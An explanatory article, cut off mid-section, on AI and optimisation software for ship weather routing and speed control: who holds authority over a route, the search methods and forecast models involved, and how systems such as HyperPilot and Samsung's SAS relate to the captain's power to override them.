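# AI ship routing and the captain's power to override it

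## Who decides where a ship goes, and where does software come in?

Ship routing is the choice of the track and speed by which a ship travels from one port to another. Geography largely determines the route on a short coastal passage, but an ocean crossing usually offers a real choice. A longer track may avoid a storm or pick up a favourable current, and a slower speed burns less fuel. Forecasters ashore have sold routing advice to merchant ships since the 1950s. Software now produces much of this advice by combining forecasts of wind, waves and currents with a model of the individual ship's performance, and on some ships it also changes speed or heading without first asking the crew on the bridge. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code, which is not yet mandatory. Most merchant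 ships still have a crew and a captain in command, but the captain is only one of several people with an interest in the route, and often somebody else is paying for it.

### The people with a say

The captain ("master" in legal texts) commands the ship. Better communications have moved much routine business ashore, but as Baltic Exchange's *The Main Components of a Vessel's Costs* explains, the captain keeps a duty of care for the ship and its cargo and cannot delegate it. The officer in charge of navigation on the bridge during a watch, called the officer of the watch, follows the plan the captain has approved and deals with traffic. This officer mostly needs a route with enough sea room and few surprises.

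The owner's office ashore, or a management company the owner hires, looks after the crew, insurance, repairs and supplies. It wants the ship undamaged and the crew relieved on time. The charterer, who hires the ship or its cargo space, wants the cargo to arrive when promised at the lowest total cost. A routing provider sells forecasts and route recommendations to either side.

Who buys the fuel depends on the contract. Under a voyage charter, the owner earns a lump sum or a rate per ton for carrying a cargo on a specific voyage. The owner pays for the fuel and so keeps whatever a better route saves. Under a time charter, the charterer hires the ship and its crew for a period at a daily rate, directs the ship within agreed limits and normally buys the fuel, but the crew still work for the owner. The charterer gains when a route saves fuel or time, while a cracked hull or an injured seafarer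 is initially the owner's responsibility. The owner has little direct reason to save fuel that the charterer buys. The main exception is that time charters usually include promised figures for speed and fuel consumption, and the charterer can claim money back if the ship falls short of them.

*Charterer's voyage instructions* recounts a dispute that arose from this split, the *Andros Mentor* arbitration (New York, 1985). The charterer told the master to follow one weather routing service from Vancouver to the Philippines. The owner had retained another service, which recommended a route further south that was about 688 miles longer. The master took the southern route, believing from earlier Pacific crossings that it would be safer and more economical, and the charterer later deducted hire for the extra time. At an assumed 12 knots, the extra 688 miles would take about 57 hours, or more than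 two days' hire.

Owners who cite safety in these disputes sometimes have another reason for rejecting a route. In a more recent arbitration described by the law firm Lester Aldridge, the owners said a storm justified departing from the route that the charterers' routing company had recommended. The tribunal found that they had never intended to follow it, because they wanted to change crew, and that their request for a different route had not mentioned safety. The routing company's report from the time also counted against them, which shows that a provider's messages during a voyage can later serve as evidence. The shipping association BIMCO drafts standard contract terms. Under its *Weather Routeing Clause for Time Charter Parties 2006* (2006), the master need not follow routing information from the charterer but must still comply with the routing service's reporting procedure, so the provider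 keeps collecting data even when the master ignores its advice.

Emissions rules have added another cost for owners and charterers to dispute. The European Union's FuelEU Maritime Regulation concerns the greenhouse gas intensity of the energy that ships use. Clyde & Co's *FuelEU Maritime series encore part 2 of 2* (2025) points out that the party responsible under the regulation may not be the one whose decisions determine that intensity. Owners and charterers can shift the cost by contract. Under BIMCO's *FuelEU Maritime Clause for Time Charter Parties 2024* (2024), the charterer pays the owner a surcharge. The calculation excludes fuel burnt during undisputed off-hire, when the ship is unavailable and the charterer owes no hire.

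### The voyage plan

A ship needs a voyage plan before it sails, whatever anyone ashore recommends. IMO's *Guidelines for Voyage Planning* (resolution A.893(21), 1999) cover the voyage from berth to berth, including the stretches with a pilot on board, and divide the work into appraisal, planning, execution and monitoring.

Appraisal means gathering all the information relevant to the voyage: the ship's stability and draught, the cargo and its stowage, charts, tides, expected traffic, climate data and whether weather routing services are available. This should show where the dangers lie and where the ship can pass safely. In the planning stage, the ship's officers plot the track on charts. They also set safe speeds, the minimum depth of water under the keel, turning points and methods for checking position, and they prepare alternatives such as a port of refuge. The captain approves the plan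 before departure.

Execution is the voyage itself. The factors to weigh include weather routing information, tides, daylight, traffic and the condition of the navigational equipment, and the captain has to consider whether any stretch has become too hazardous to attempt as planned. During monitoring, which happens at the same time, officers closely and continuously check the ship's progress against the plan, and they mark and record any change.

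The resolution is guidance for meeting a duty set by SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety. SOLAS requires a plan to leave sufficient sea room throughout the voyage and anticipate all known navigational hazards and adverse weather. International Registries, which administers the Marshall Islands ship registry, tells ships that the resolution's components enable them to comply.

IMO's 1999 text asks for the captain's approval before departure. It asks that later changes be consistent with the guidelines and clearly recorded, but it doesn't state who must approve them. This gap matters once software can revise a route at sea. The natural reading is that the captain must approve later changes too, but IMO had little reason to say so when a person made every change.

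### How the plan reaches the rudder

ECDIS, the electronic chart system, displays the route and the ship's position on it. IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022) apply to equipment installed from 2029, and equipment installed between 2026 and 2028 may meet either these or the previous standards. The equipment must let the officer add, move and delete waypoints (the positions that define the track), run a check of the complete route, and set how far the ship can stray sideways from the track before an alarm sounds. The officer also selects a safety contour, a depth line that the display emphasises, and an alarm is triggered if the ship is about to pass too close to it. The default contour is 30 metres. During the voyage the officer can modify the route or switch to an alternative.

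The alerts that IMO lists for ECDIS cover things such as depth, charted dangers, special areas, departure from the track and equipment failure. None concerns wind or waves, so a route can pass the chart check and still take the ship into seas it should avoid.

A basic autopilot holds a heading, the direction in which the bow points. If a one-knot current pushes across the ship's path for three hours, the ship drifts three nautical miles off its line while the bow keeps pointing the same way. A track control system measures the distance from the line and steers to reduce it, and more complete versions also make the planned turns. The International Electrotechnical Commission revised its standard for these systems in October 2025. *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2025) allows the operator to plan the track in the system or import it, and allows manufacturers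 to combine steering with control of speed along the track. An informative annex covers propulsion commands, which can be open-loop, where the system commands a setting expected to give the right speed, or closed-loop, where it measures the speed and corrects the command. The annex also includes an alert for when the ship cannot keep its timetable.

The same standard includes an override function, which IEC defines as an intentional, fast change from automatic to temporary manual control. It also includes an automatic call to a "back-up navigator", usually another officer whom the captain has designated to help on the bridge. Equipment could already steer a merchant ship along a line without a human order for each rudder movement. The newer development is that the line itself may come from a program ashore and may move several times during a voyage.

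### How advice turned into commands

Captains used records of past weather long before they had useful forecasts. In the mid-nineteenth century, Matthew Fontaine Maury compiled records of winds and currents from ships' logbooks and recommended routes for each season. These routes were based on seasonal averages, so they could not account for where a storm would be the following week. Even so, *Weather Routing*, a chapter of the American navigation manual known as Bowditch, credits them with cutting the average passage from New York to California round Cape Horn from 183 days to 139.

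Forecasts began to supply that in the 1950s. Verploegh's *The Weather Routing of Merchant Ships* (1963) describes earlier American experiments in which wave charts and extended forecasts sometimes let a ship take a more direct route without meeting a severe storm. Without them, the captain would have gone south and taken much longer. So part of the early gain came from reducing the captain's safety margin where the forecast suggested it was unnecessary, which is still, broadly, why captains are wary of routing advice. According to Pickhardt, Howard Kaster, a United Airlines meteorologist, founded one of the first commercial routing firms in the 1950s, and the US Navy started its own service in 1958. The savings were large enough to interest shipping lines. In the same set of papers, Wepster and Verploegh (1963) reported on a trial by the Holland-America Line and the Dutch meteorological institute;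 an earlier programme had cut travel time by an average of 14 hours over 1,000 routes.

For decades the provider's forecasters and computers stayed ashore. They sent the ship a recommendation before departure and updates when the forecast changed, first by radio or telex and later by e-mail. Someone on the bridge then plotted the new track. A second kind of service sent weather data instead, and a computer on board did the calculation, which gave the captain more freedom to compare alternatives. Route plans also became data files. The International Hydrographic Organization's *Proposed amendments to resolution MSC.232(82)* supported a standard digital exchange of route plans for ECDIS, so that officers would not have to type them in.

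Weather routing traditionally meant choosing a track from forecasts. Voyage optimisation also sets the speed and takes account of fuel, arrival time, emissions and contract terms, and the software can repeat the calculation during the voyage. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Time, Not Distance*, quotes managers at the routing company StormGeo who still want an experienced analyst to check a recommendation and talk to the crew. Kongsberg Maritime, which makes ships' control systems, told Fuhrmann that optimisation delivers its value only when its results flow directly into propulsion, power management and navigation. Kongsberg sells that connection and so has an interest in the argument, but the technical point is reasonable, because a speed recommendation saves nothing until a person or a system changes the speed.

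### Four decisions that "routing" hides

The ocean route is the broad choice, such as whether to pass north or south of a storm. The captain decides it before departure and may revisit it daily. According to Bowditch, weather routing helps most on open-water passages of about 1,500 miles or more where weather affects the choice of route. The captain usually has time to ask a question or get a second forecast.

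The speed profile is the planned speed on each stretch of the route. It matters commercially because it largely determines fuel use and arrival time, but it also affects safety because it determines where the ship will be when a storm crosses its path. In shallow water, a ship sinks deeper as it goes faster, which reduces the clearance under its keel.

Small deviations around the track are changes of a few degrees or a short distance to one side, perhaps to reduce rolling or stay farther from a shoal. Being a mile off the track matters little in mid-ocean but can put a ship aground in a channel. These decisions depend heavily on local judgment. For example, waves nearly as long as the ship can bend the hull dangerously, and Bowditch leaves it to the captain to change course or speed because the danger may be more apparent on board than to an agency ashore.

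The officer of the watch has minutes to avoid another ship, and relies on lookout, radar and the international collision regulations. Weather forecasts don't show nearby vessels, such as a fishing boat two miles ahead. A program that chooses excellent ocean routes may be unable to avoid collisions, so saying that software "routes the ship" means little without specifying which of these decisions it covers.

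### How much authority the software has

For each decision, the software can have one of four levels of authority.

| Level | What happens | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| Software advises | The program recommends a change, such as a track south of a storm | Decide, then make the change themselves |
| Acts after approval | The program prepares a change, such as a new speed schedule, and carries it out once a person accepts it | Judge the proposal before accepting |
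| Acts unless stopped | The program makes the change while a person supervises | Notice a bad change and override it in time |
| Acts unsupervised | The program makes the change with nobody watching that function | Set the limits beforehand and respond if the system calls |

Moving from software that "acts after approval" to software that "acts unless stopped" reverses the effect of an officer's silence. If the officer is busy or has not understood the proposal, the change now goes ahead, whereas before it would have waited for approval.

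Ordinary track control shows why a level of authority has to refer to a particular decision. The captain approves the planned track, and the system then moves the rudder without further approval. It steers unless someone stops it, but it has no authority over the ocean route. If a program may also redraw the track and send it straight to track control, the software has more authority over the route, even though the steering equipment is the same.

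The classification society DNV, which sets technical standards for ships and checks ships against them, makes similar distinctions in its *AROS Class Notations*. Decision support corresponds roughly to advising, supervised autonomy to acting unless stopped, and full autonomy to acting unsupervised. The notations also include remote control by a person elsewhere, but they have no separate label for acting after approval. DNV assigns these modes function by function, so one ship may have decision support for navigation on part of a voyage, supervised autonomy on another part, and remote control of its machinery.

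## How does the software choose a route and a speed?

Routing software searches for the track and speeds that have the lowest predicted cost and stay within a set of limits. The prediction depends on the weather forecast and on the performance model, which estimates the ship's speed and fuel use in given conditions.

Machine learning may supply the forecast, the performance model or both. The search is usually conventional optimisation, and some of its methods date from the 1950s and 1960s. A product sold as AI routing may therefore use no machine learning in the step that picks the route.

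### The problem in symbols

Suppose the program divides the voyage into n short segments. On segment i the ship spends tᵢ hours at speed vᵢ in weather wᵢ, and the performance model gives its fuel use per hour, f(vᵢ, wᵢ). The program chooses waypoints and speeds to

minimise f(v₁, w₁)·t₁ + f(v₂, w₂)·t₂ + … + f(vₙ, wₙ)·tₙ

on condition that:

- the segment times add up to no more than the time available
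- the water is deep enough for the ship's draught, the extra sinkage that comes with speed, and a safety margin
- the track avoids land, closed areas and anywhere else the owner has ruled out
- the engine power stays between its minimum and maximum
- rolling and vertical acceleration stay below set values (simpler programs limit wind speed and wave height instead).

The weather a ship meets on each segment of its route depends on when it gets there. Slowing down on the second day changes the waves it meets on the sixth, so a program that chooses the route before the speeds can miss the best combination of the two.

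The software can minimise total cost instead of fuel alone, because a charterer who pays hire also pays for time. If a ship travelling at speed v burns k·v² tons of fuel per mile, fuel costs p per ton and the ship costs h per hour, each mile costs p·k·v² + h/v. This cost is lowest when v³ = h/(2pk). Doubling the hire rate raises the cheapest speed by about 26%, and doubling the fuel price lowers it by about 21%. A program that minimises fuel can therefore recommend a different speed from one that minimises cost, even for the same ship on the same day.

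A hard limit rules out any route that breaks it, while a soft limit only penalises the route, so the software may still choose it if it saves enough fuel. Precioso, Suárez and colleagues (2026), in *BERS*, describe a routing method with soft limits of 20 metres per second for wind and 7 metres for waves. The penalty rises with the square of the excess, so a small excess adds very little. They tested the method on 366 daily departures from Tokyo to Los Angeles. When the simulated ship had sails to help propel it, four of the routes still went into waves above 7 metres, for an average of 14.5 hours, and the worst exceeded the limit by more than 2 metres. Somebody has to choose how heavily to weight such penalties, and a captain can't see that choice in the finished route.

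### The forecast fields

Forecast centres publish wind and wave forecasts as numbers on a grid. *Weather-Aware Ship Route Optimization Considering Forecast Uncertainties* (Marjanović, 2026) uses the American Global Forecast System, which has a grid point every quarter of a degree, or about 27 kilometres at mid-latitudes. A new forecast comes out four times a day, with values every three hours for the first five days and every six hours for the next two.

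For each point and time, the files give the speed and direction of the wind and the height, period and direction of the waves. They separate wind waves, which the local wind raises, from swell, which has travelled from a storm elsewhere. The height given is the significant wave height, the average of the highest third of the waves, so a ship will meet individual waves well above the forecast figure. Data on currents come from ocean models. The routing program interpolates between grid points and forecast times to estimate conditions wherever the ship will be.

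Marjanović cites a rule that a model properly represents only features spanning at least about five grid lengths, which here means about 135 kilometres. Interpolating between six-hourly values can also add an error of 10 to 20% when conditions change quickly. The data are adequate for deciding which side of a large storm to pass, but much less so near a headland or in a strait, where the officer of the watch may see conditions quite different from those in the file.

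### The performance model

The same waves slow a small coaster much more than a large container ship, so the program needs a model of the particular ship. *Estimation and Optimization of Ship Fuel Consumption in Maritime* (Marijan, Mohammed and Zaman, 2026) draws on 140 papers and sorts the models into physics-based, data-driven and hybrid types.

A physics-based model adds up the resistance the ship meets from calm water, wind, waves, growth on the hull and shallow water. Resistance multiplied by speed gives the power needed to move the hull. The model then allows for losses in the propeller and shaft to find the engine's power, and multiplies that by the engine's fuel use per kilowatt-hour to get fuel use per hour. This approach needs little operating history, but it needs details of the hull, propeller and engine that may not be public.

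A data-driven model uses machine learning to relate past fuel use to speed, draught, weather and other measurements. Much of the data comes from noon reports, which crews enter by hand once a day. Each report gives a single fuel figure for 24 hours in which the ship may have met several kinds of weather, so it is a poor basis for predicting fuel use over the next few hours. Onboard sensors record every few seconds, but they drift and need calibration, and owners rarely share the data.

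Among the results that Marijan and colleagues list, Papandreou and Ziakopoulos (2022) predicted main-engine fuel use with an error of about 5%, and Yan and colleagues (2024) predicted hourly use with an average error of 7.5%. Some published scores are much better but less useful for planning a route. Uyanık and colleagues (2020) explained 99.999% of the variation in daily fuel use, but their inputs included shaft power and the flow of fuel to the engine, which can't be measured before the voyage.

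A predicted saving of 3% can be meaningful even if the model's fuel estimates are off by 5%. A model that overestimates fuel on one route will probably overestimate it on the alternative too, so the comparison may still be right. An error that varies with the weather is more serious, because weather is the main difference between the routes. Captains try to avoid severe seas, so a data-driven model has probably been trained on few examples of them.

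Hybrid models partly address this. In the most common design, a physics-based model makes a first estimate and a machine-learning model corrects the remaining error. Another design penalises the learned model during training if its predictions break physical rules. Neural networks can also replace slow physics calculations with faster estimates. Marjanović trained one to estimate the speed a ship can reach in given waves, which a route search may need to do many thousands of times.

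A captain may reasonably ask why the model predicts that one route will burn less fuel than another. Researchers often explain such predictions with SHAP, a technique that assigns each input, such as draught or wind, a share of the prediction. But they apply SHAP after training the model, and Marijan and colleagues point out that its explanation may not match how the model reached the prediction.

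### A worked example: steady speed, then waves

A ship's engine power, and therefore its fuel use per hour, rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so fuel use per mile rises roughly with the square. Suppose a ship has 240 hours to cover 3,360 nautical miles. At a steady 14 knots, its fuel use is proportional to 3,360 × 14², or 658,560. It could also cover half the distance at 12 knots, in 140 hours, and half at 16.8 knots, in 100 hours. It would arrive at the same time, but its fuel use would be proportional to 1,680 × 12² + 1,680 × 16.8², or about 716,080, so the steady speed burns about 8% less fuel.

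Sailing half the voyage fast and half slowly burns more fuel than holding a steady speed and arriving at the same time. In calm water, the order makes no difference. A captain who hurries for the first five days to build up a reserve and then slows down burns as much extra fuel as one who starts slowly and has to catch up.

If head seas raise fuel use per mile by 30% throughout the second half of the voyage, the ship uses the least fuel by sailing at about 14.6 knots in the calm half and 13.4 in the rough half. This saves only 0.6% compared with a steady 14 knots, so fine adjustments of speed save very little fuel when the rough water is unavoidable.

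Avoiding the rough water can achieve more. Suppose a storm covers the second half of the track until hour 130, doubles fuel per mile there, and then clears. There are at least three ways to deal with it:

| Plan | Speeds | Fuel compared with a calm voyage at 14 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 14 knots throughout, with ten hours in the storm | 4.2% more |
| Arrive as the storm clears | 12.9 knots, then 15.3 | 2.1% more |
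| Go round, adding 100 miles | 14.4 knots throughout | 9.2% more |

The detour uses a lot of fuel because the ship has to go faster to arrive on time. With a fixed arrival time, fuel use rises with the cube of the distance, so a route that is 3% longer uses about 9% more fuel. The detour may still be the right choice for safety, but a program that minimises fuel will choose it only if a limit or penalty rules out the other two options.

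These figures depend on the fuel curve. According to Marijan and colleagues, the cubic law may no longer apply once a ship has been in service for about a year. If fuel per mile rose only in direct proportion to speed, holding a steady 14 knots would save less than 3% in the first example. A good program uses a curve fitted to the ship, which needs updating as the hull gets dirty.

### Searching for the route

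The example had three plans, but a ship crossing an ocean could follow an unlimited number of tracks, each at many possible speeds. Search methods differ in how they reduce the number of options.

The isochrone method calculates where the ship could be after, say, six hours on different headings. The line through the farthest points is an isochrone, or line of equal time. The program repeats the step from points on that line until it reaches the destination, then traces the route backwards. The method is quick, easy to draw on a chart, and well suited to finding the fastest route at constant engine power. It is less suitable when the program also varies speed to save fuel, because the farthest point the ship can reach is not usually the one that takes the least fuel.

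Dynamic programming divides the ocean into a grid of positions and times. It relies on a simple rule:

cheapest cost from here = the lowest value of (cost of the next leg + cheapest cost from where that leg ends)

The program works through the grid and stores each answer, so it never solves the same remaining voyage twice. Because time is part of the grid, it can handle both moving storms and a fixed arrival time. But the grid can get very large. One with 100 steps along the route, 50 positions across it and 200 possible times has a million combinations, and every further variable multiplies that number. The method is still popular. In SWOPP3, a benchmark in which ten teams routed the same ship on the same 366 departure dates, Precioso and colleagues report that six teams used dynamic programming, two used genetic algorithms and one used isochrones.

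A\* (pronounced "A star") also works on a grid or network of points but tries to examine fewer of them. It ranks each point n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of getting there and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. If h never overestimates the remaining cost, A\* finds the cheapest route on the network. For a fuel calculation, the obvious estimate is calm-water fuel over the direct distance. However, a strong following current can make the true cost lower than that, and the guarantee then fails.

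Even with a valid estimate, the best route on the network may not be the best at sea, because the ship can travel only along the links provided. Network methods work well for avoiding land and closed areas, since the program can delete any link that crosses them. A fixed arrival time is harder to meet, because these methods build a route one leg at a time and the total time is known only at the end. VISIR-2, an open-source program that uses network search, accounts for the angle at which waves strike a motor vessel (Mannarini, 2024). CMCC (2025), the climate research centre in Italy that publishes the code, says that VISIR-2 finds the routes with the least distance, time or carbon dioxide emissions, and that its computing time grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem.

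Evolutionary methods start with a population of complete routes. The program alters and combines them, keeps the better ones, and repeats. It can score routes by almost any measure, including the output of a performance model whose internal calculations aren't visible. A multi-objective version keeps each route unless another beats it on every measure, such as fuel, time and exposure to waves. The captain or owner can then see trade-offs that a single weighted score would hide, such as adding two hours to avoid the worst of a storm. However, the search is partly random, doesn't guarantee the best route, and may fail to find a valid one among complicated obstacles.

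Continuous local optimisation starts with one route and moves each waypoint slightly in the direction that improves the route. The waypoints aren't restricted to a grid, so the resulting tracks are smooth and finely adjusted. But the method only refines the route it starts with. If that route passes north of a storm and the best one passes south, small adjustments are unlikely to reach the southern route.

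BERS combines the evolutionary and local approaches. It describes each candidate route as a smooth curve with 10 control points on the Atlantic crossing or 15 on the Pacific, so the evolutionary stage has few numbers to adjust. The program then converts the best curve into 178 or 293 waypoints, about two hours apart, and refines their positions. This refinement reduced energy use on at least 95% of departures. In SWOPP3, BERS came within 1.1% of the best entry. Its reported computing time was less than 0.01 processor-hours per departure, while some competitors needed more than 10.

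The BERS tests also show that an optimiser can choose extreme speeds when it has no direct limits on them. Precioso and colleagues set none, and although their ship averaged between 8 and 9 knots, its speed was close to zero on a few segments and above 20 knots on others. None of the 1,464 final routes crossed land, but the check used coastlines and not water depth, so each route would still need the chart check that ECDIS provides. All the tests used a single 88-metre cargo ship design and reconstructed past weather, which no ship has in advance. Precioso and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method can cope with forecast error.

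Reinforcement learning is the only approach here in which machine learning chooses the route. A program makes many simulated voyages, receives a reward after each move, and develops a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next move. *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Data-Driven Maritime Navigation* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2025) divides the Gulf of St. Lawrence into 8,687 hexagons of about 36 square kilometres each. Its policy selects a direction and a speed at every step. The reward depends on progress, fuel, time, wind and how often ships have used that stretch of water. Blocking impossible moves, such as moving onto land, clearly improved the results.

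A trained policy can respond quickly, but it doesn't guarantee the cheapest route, even on its own grid. Its performance in an unusual storm depends on the conditions it was trained on, and Vaidheeswaran and colleagues included wind but not waves. They also note that earlier systems were often trained for a single pair of ports. Rewarding well-used water is sensible in a coastal channel, where other ships' tracks are evidence of safe depth, but it seems less sensible in mid-ocean, where routing is meant to improve on the usual track. For now, a conventional search looks like the better choice for ocean crossings, because people can at least check its objective and limits.

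### When the forecast changes

When a ship leaves on a ten-day voyage, the weather forecast is much less reliable for the last few days than for the first few. The software therefore usually plans the whole voyage, has the ship follow the first part, and plans the rest again when a new forecast arrives. This method is called a rolling horizon, and control engineers call it model predictive control.

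Small forecast changes can make the recommended route switch back and forth. Marjanović therefore only changes the route if the new plan is better by a minimum amount and a minimum time has passed since the last change. BERS can search for a route fast enough to run every 6 to 12 hours, but the forecast also has to reach the program, somebody has to check the data, and the new route needs approval. Precioso and colleagues haven't yet tested BERS through this full cycle.

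Marjanović measured how quickly forecasts deteriorate, using data for the North Atlantic from January to April 2025. These are the typical errors when the waves were 2.5 to 4 metres high:

| Forecast | One day ahead | Seven days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wave height | 0.05–0.12 m | 0.64–1.04 m |
| Wave period | 0.11–0.17 s | 1.16–1.4 s |
| Wave direction | 1.3–3.4° | 17–31° |
| Wind speed | 0.45–0.85 m/s | 3.0–4.4 m/s |
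| Wind direction | 3.5–4.8° | 38–46° |

The one-day figures probably overstate how accurate the forecasts are. There are few buoys in the open ocean, so Marjanović treated the most recent short-range forecast as the truth and compared older forecasts with it. This comparison can't detect errors that both forecasts share. Satellite measurements of wave height are also uncertain, by 0.25 to 0.5 metres.

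Wave resistance rises roughly with the square of wave height, so underestimating the waves affects a fuel estimate more than overestimating them by the same amount, and the errors don't cancel out over a long voyage. Suppose the forecast is for 3-metre waves that add 20% to the ship's calm-water resistance. If the waves turn out to be 3.8 metres high, the ship needs about 10% more fuel than planned to keep its speed. If they are 2.2 metres high, it needs about 8% less. If the crew keep the engine at the planned power in the higher waves, the ship slows by about 3% and loses roughly three-quarters of an hour each day.

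An error in the forecast's timing can change which plan burns less fuel. In the earlier example, slowing down to let the storm clear at hour 130 saved fuel. If the storm clears at hour 150 instead, slowing down burns 12.9% more fuel than a calm voyage, while keeping a steady 14 knots burns 12.5% more. Slowing down is worse because the ship uses up its spare time and then has to hurry through the storm it was trying to miss. A new forecast on the third or fourth day might show the delay in time to change speed, which is the best argument for recalculating often.

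An ensemble forecast gives some warning before then. The forecast centre runs its model many times with slightly different starting conditions, and sometimes small changes to the model itself. If the storm clears by hour 130 in 40 of 50 runs, the waiting plan has roughly an 80% chance of working, provided the ensemble is well calibrated. The routing program can calculate fuel use and arrival time for each run and show a range for each instead of a single figure.

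Many routing programs lose this information by averaging the runs first, which Marjanović criticises. Even a correct average is misleading. If half the runs forecast 2.2-metre waves and half forecast 3.8-metre waves, the average height is 3 metres, but the average wave resistance is about 7% higher than in steady 3-metre waves.

Marjanović's most elaborate method uses A\* to find an overall path and then tests control decisions against several weather scenarios. The program has to choose one next action for all the scenarios, because nobody yet knows which will happen. It minimises the average cost but gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, such as the most expensive tenth. A higher weight produces a more cautious plan that usually costs a little more. In Marjanović's simulated voyages, planning that accounted for uncertainty gave more reliable arrival times and fuel estimates than classical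 voyage planning.

### What machine-learned forecasts changed

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and steps it forward using the equations of physics. A machine-learning model instead learns from decades of records how one state tends to follow another. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running such a model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS improved on the physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

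The first version did not forecast waves, which limited its use for routing. Version 2 added them on 12 May 2026. ECMWF describes the new product as its first operational data-driven wave forecast, with four forecasts a day and values every six hours for 15 days. The model's low computing needs help most with ensemble forecasts like this one, because a centre has to run the model many times for each forecast.

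*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the wave model was trained to predict conditions six hours ahead. The model reaches longer ranges by using each prediction as the input for the next. Compared with satellite measurements, its medium-range errors in wave height were about 10% smaller than those of the physics-based system, which makes a five-day wave forecast about as good as a four-day one used to be. This helps when planning how to pass a storm, although an error of 0.8 metres still only falls to about 0.72.

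The satellite comparison covered May to August 2024, so it missed the northern winter, when routing across the North Atlantic and North Pacific matters most. Hahner and colleagues also found that the model underestimates the strongest winds. Its training penalises the square of each error, which favours smooth, moderate predictions over extremes. The highest waves didn't show this bias, partly because the training data included corrected winds. A routing program with a wind limit could still accept a route based on this forecast that it would reject using a physics-based one. Comparing the two forecasts is a sensible precaution when a planned track runs close to a storm.

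The wave model did worse than the physics-based system near the edge of sea ice, where waves die away over a short distance. An experimental version that also predicts sea ice and surface currents performed better there.

The machine-learned AIFS still depends on the older physics-based system, because it starts each run from that system's estimate of current conditions. This caused a problem when ECMWF prepared to upgrade the physics-based system. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that feeding the new estimates into the first version of AIFS increased its air temperature errors by up to 20%. ECMWF retrained AIFS on examples of the new data before switching both systems over on the same day. A routing company that runs its own copy of a learned model would need to do something similar whenever its input data changes.

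## What do today's systems change without asking the bridge?

On most ships, routing software changes nothing by itself. In *HyperPilot*, a description of its speed automation product, the maritime software company DeepSea says that most fleets receive speed plans based on the weather, pass them to the ship once a day and rely on the crew to carry them out. An officer reads the plan and moves the engine control. The software has no connection to the engine or the rudder, so a captain who disagrees with the plan has nothing to disengage, and the crew leave the controls where they are.

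Some collision-warning software also only advises. Orca AI's camera-based lookout detects hazards and ranks them for the officer of the watch, who decides what to do. MarineLink's *Orca AI, Samsung Heavy Industries Join Forces to Advance Autonomous Vessel Technology* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 ships use the company's platform.

### How closely crews follow a speed plan

DeepSea says ships keep to the optimal speeds about 40% of the time when crews make the changes by hand, and about 90–100% of the time when its system makes them. It credits the system with a 2.8% fuel saving on top of the saving from the optimisation itself.

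DeepSea, which sells the automation, doesn't say how many ships these figures cover or how close a speed must be to the plan to count as optimal. If the plan calls for 14 knots and the ship makes 13.8, it complies with a margin of half a knot but not with a margin of a tenth of a knot.

Still, a large gap is plausible. A good plan may require many small speed changes, and the officer of the watch has more urgent things to do. DeepSea blames overburdened crews, but it also points out that priorities, weather and commercial needs change during a voyage. The compliance figure falls both when an officer forgets to change speed and when a captain deliberately slows down because the bow is slamming into the waves. Automation corrects the officer's mistake, but it would also keep the slamming ship at the planned speed until a safety limit tripped or somebody stopped it. A figure near 100% is good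 evidence that the equipment carries out plans reliably, but the ship benefits only if the plans are good.

### HyperPilot: the plan goes to the engine

Automatic control of a ship's engine is not new. Nabtesco, DeepSea's parent company, sells a device called Telegraph Agent, which works much like cruise control in a car. According to Ship Technology, it adjusts engine output to match a speed, power or number of revolutions per minute (RPM) that the crew have set. As DeepSea's *Supervised speed automation* explains, the crew must enter each new target in systems of this kind, whereas HyperPilot enters the targets for them.

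Staff ashore plan the route and speeds with Pythia, DeepSea's voyage optimisation program, and send the plan to the ship by satellite. The route file goes to ECDIS, and HyperPilot divides the plan into a speed instruction for each stretch between waypoints. As the ship moves, HyperPilot passes the instruction for the ship's current position to the speed pilot, which adjusts the engine. HyperPilot then compares the ship's position, speed and conditions with the plan and alerts users if they differ. It controls only propulsion, so steering stays with the crew and whatever autopilot or track control they use.

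When DeepSea (2024) announced HyperPilot, it said the system would follow the officers' own route and speed plans. DeepSea now says that teams ashore make the decisions and the system executes them directly, under the captain's supervision. It also says the crew set the operating limits, monitor the system and can intervene or disengage it whenever necessary. It doesn't mention an officer having to accept a revised plan before the engine follows it.

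The software's level of authority depends on whether an officer has to load each revised plan. If so, the software needs approval to change the plan, but it can adjust the engine within an accepted plan unless someone stops it. If a revised plan takes effect as soon as it arrives, an office ashore can change the ship's speed while the captain is asleep, and the officer of the watch has to notice the change. An owner who buys such a system should find out which arrangement applies, and the captain should know before sailing.

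HyperPilot disengages automatically if the ship deviates from its course, its schedule or its safe operating limits. This is sensible because a speed plan assumes that the ship is on its track and roughly on time. If the ship is six hours late, the speed planned for its current position may take it into a storm the plan was meant to avoid. But heavy weather tends to push a ship off its track and behind schedule, so the system is likely to hand back control of the speed when the officer is already busy.

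In June 2024, HyperPilot received type approval from DNV, the first DNV had given to a system that sends automatic speed adjustments to a propulsion control system. Type approval means a product design meets the classification society's rules and the relevant standards, so DNV doesn't have to assess the design afresh for every ship. DeepSea expected full-scale trials to begin the following quarter. The certificate is useful evidence about the equipment, but not about the speed plans that somebody later sends to it.

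### Samsung's Pacific crossing

The South Korean shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries has tested a system that generates its own speed changes during a voyage. From 25 August to 6 September 2025, it ran the Samsung Autonomous Ship system (SAS) on an Evergreen container ship travelling about 10,000 kilometres between Oakland, California, and Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The Maritime Executive's *AI Based Autonomous Navigation Guides Boxship During Pacific Crossing* identifies the ship as *Ever Max*, which can carry about 15,500 TEU (twenty-foot equivalent container units).

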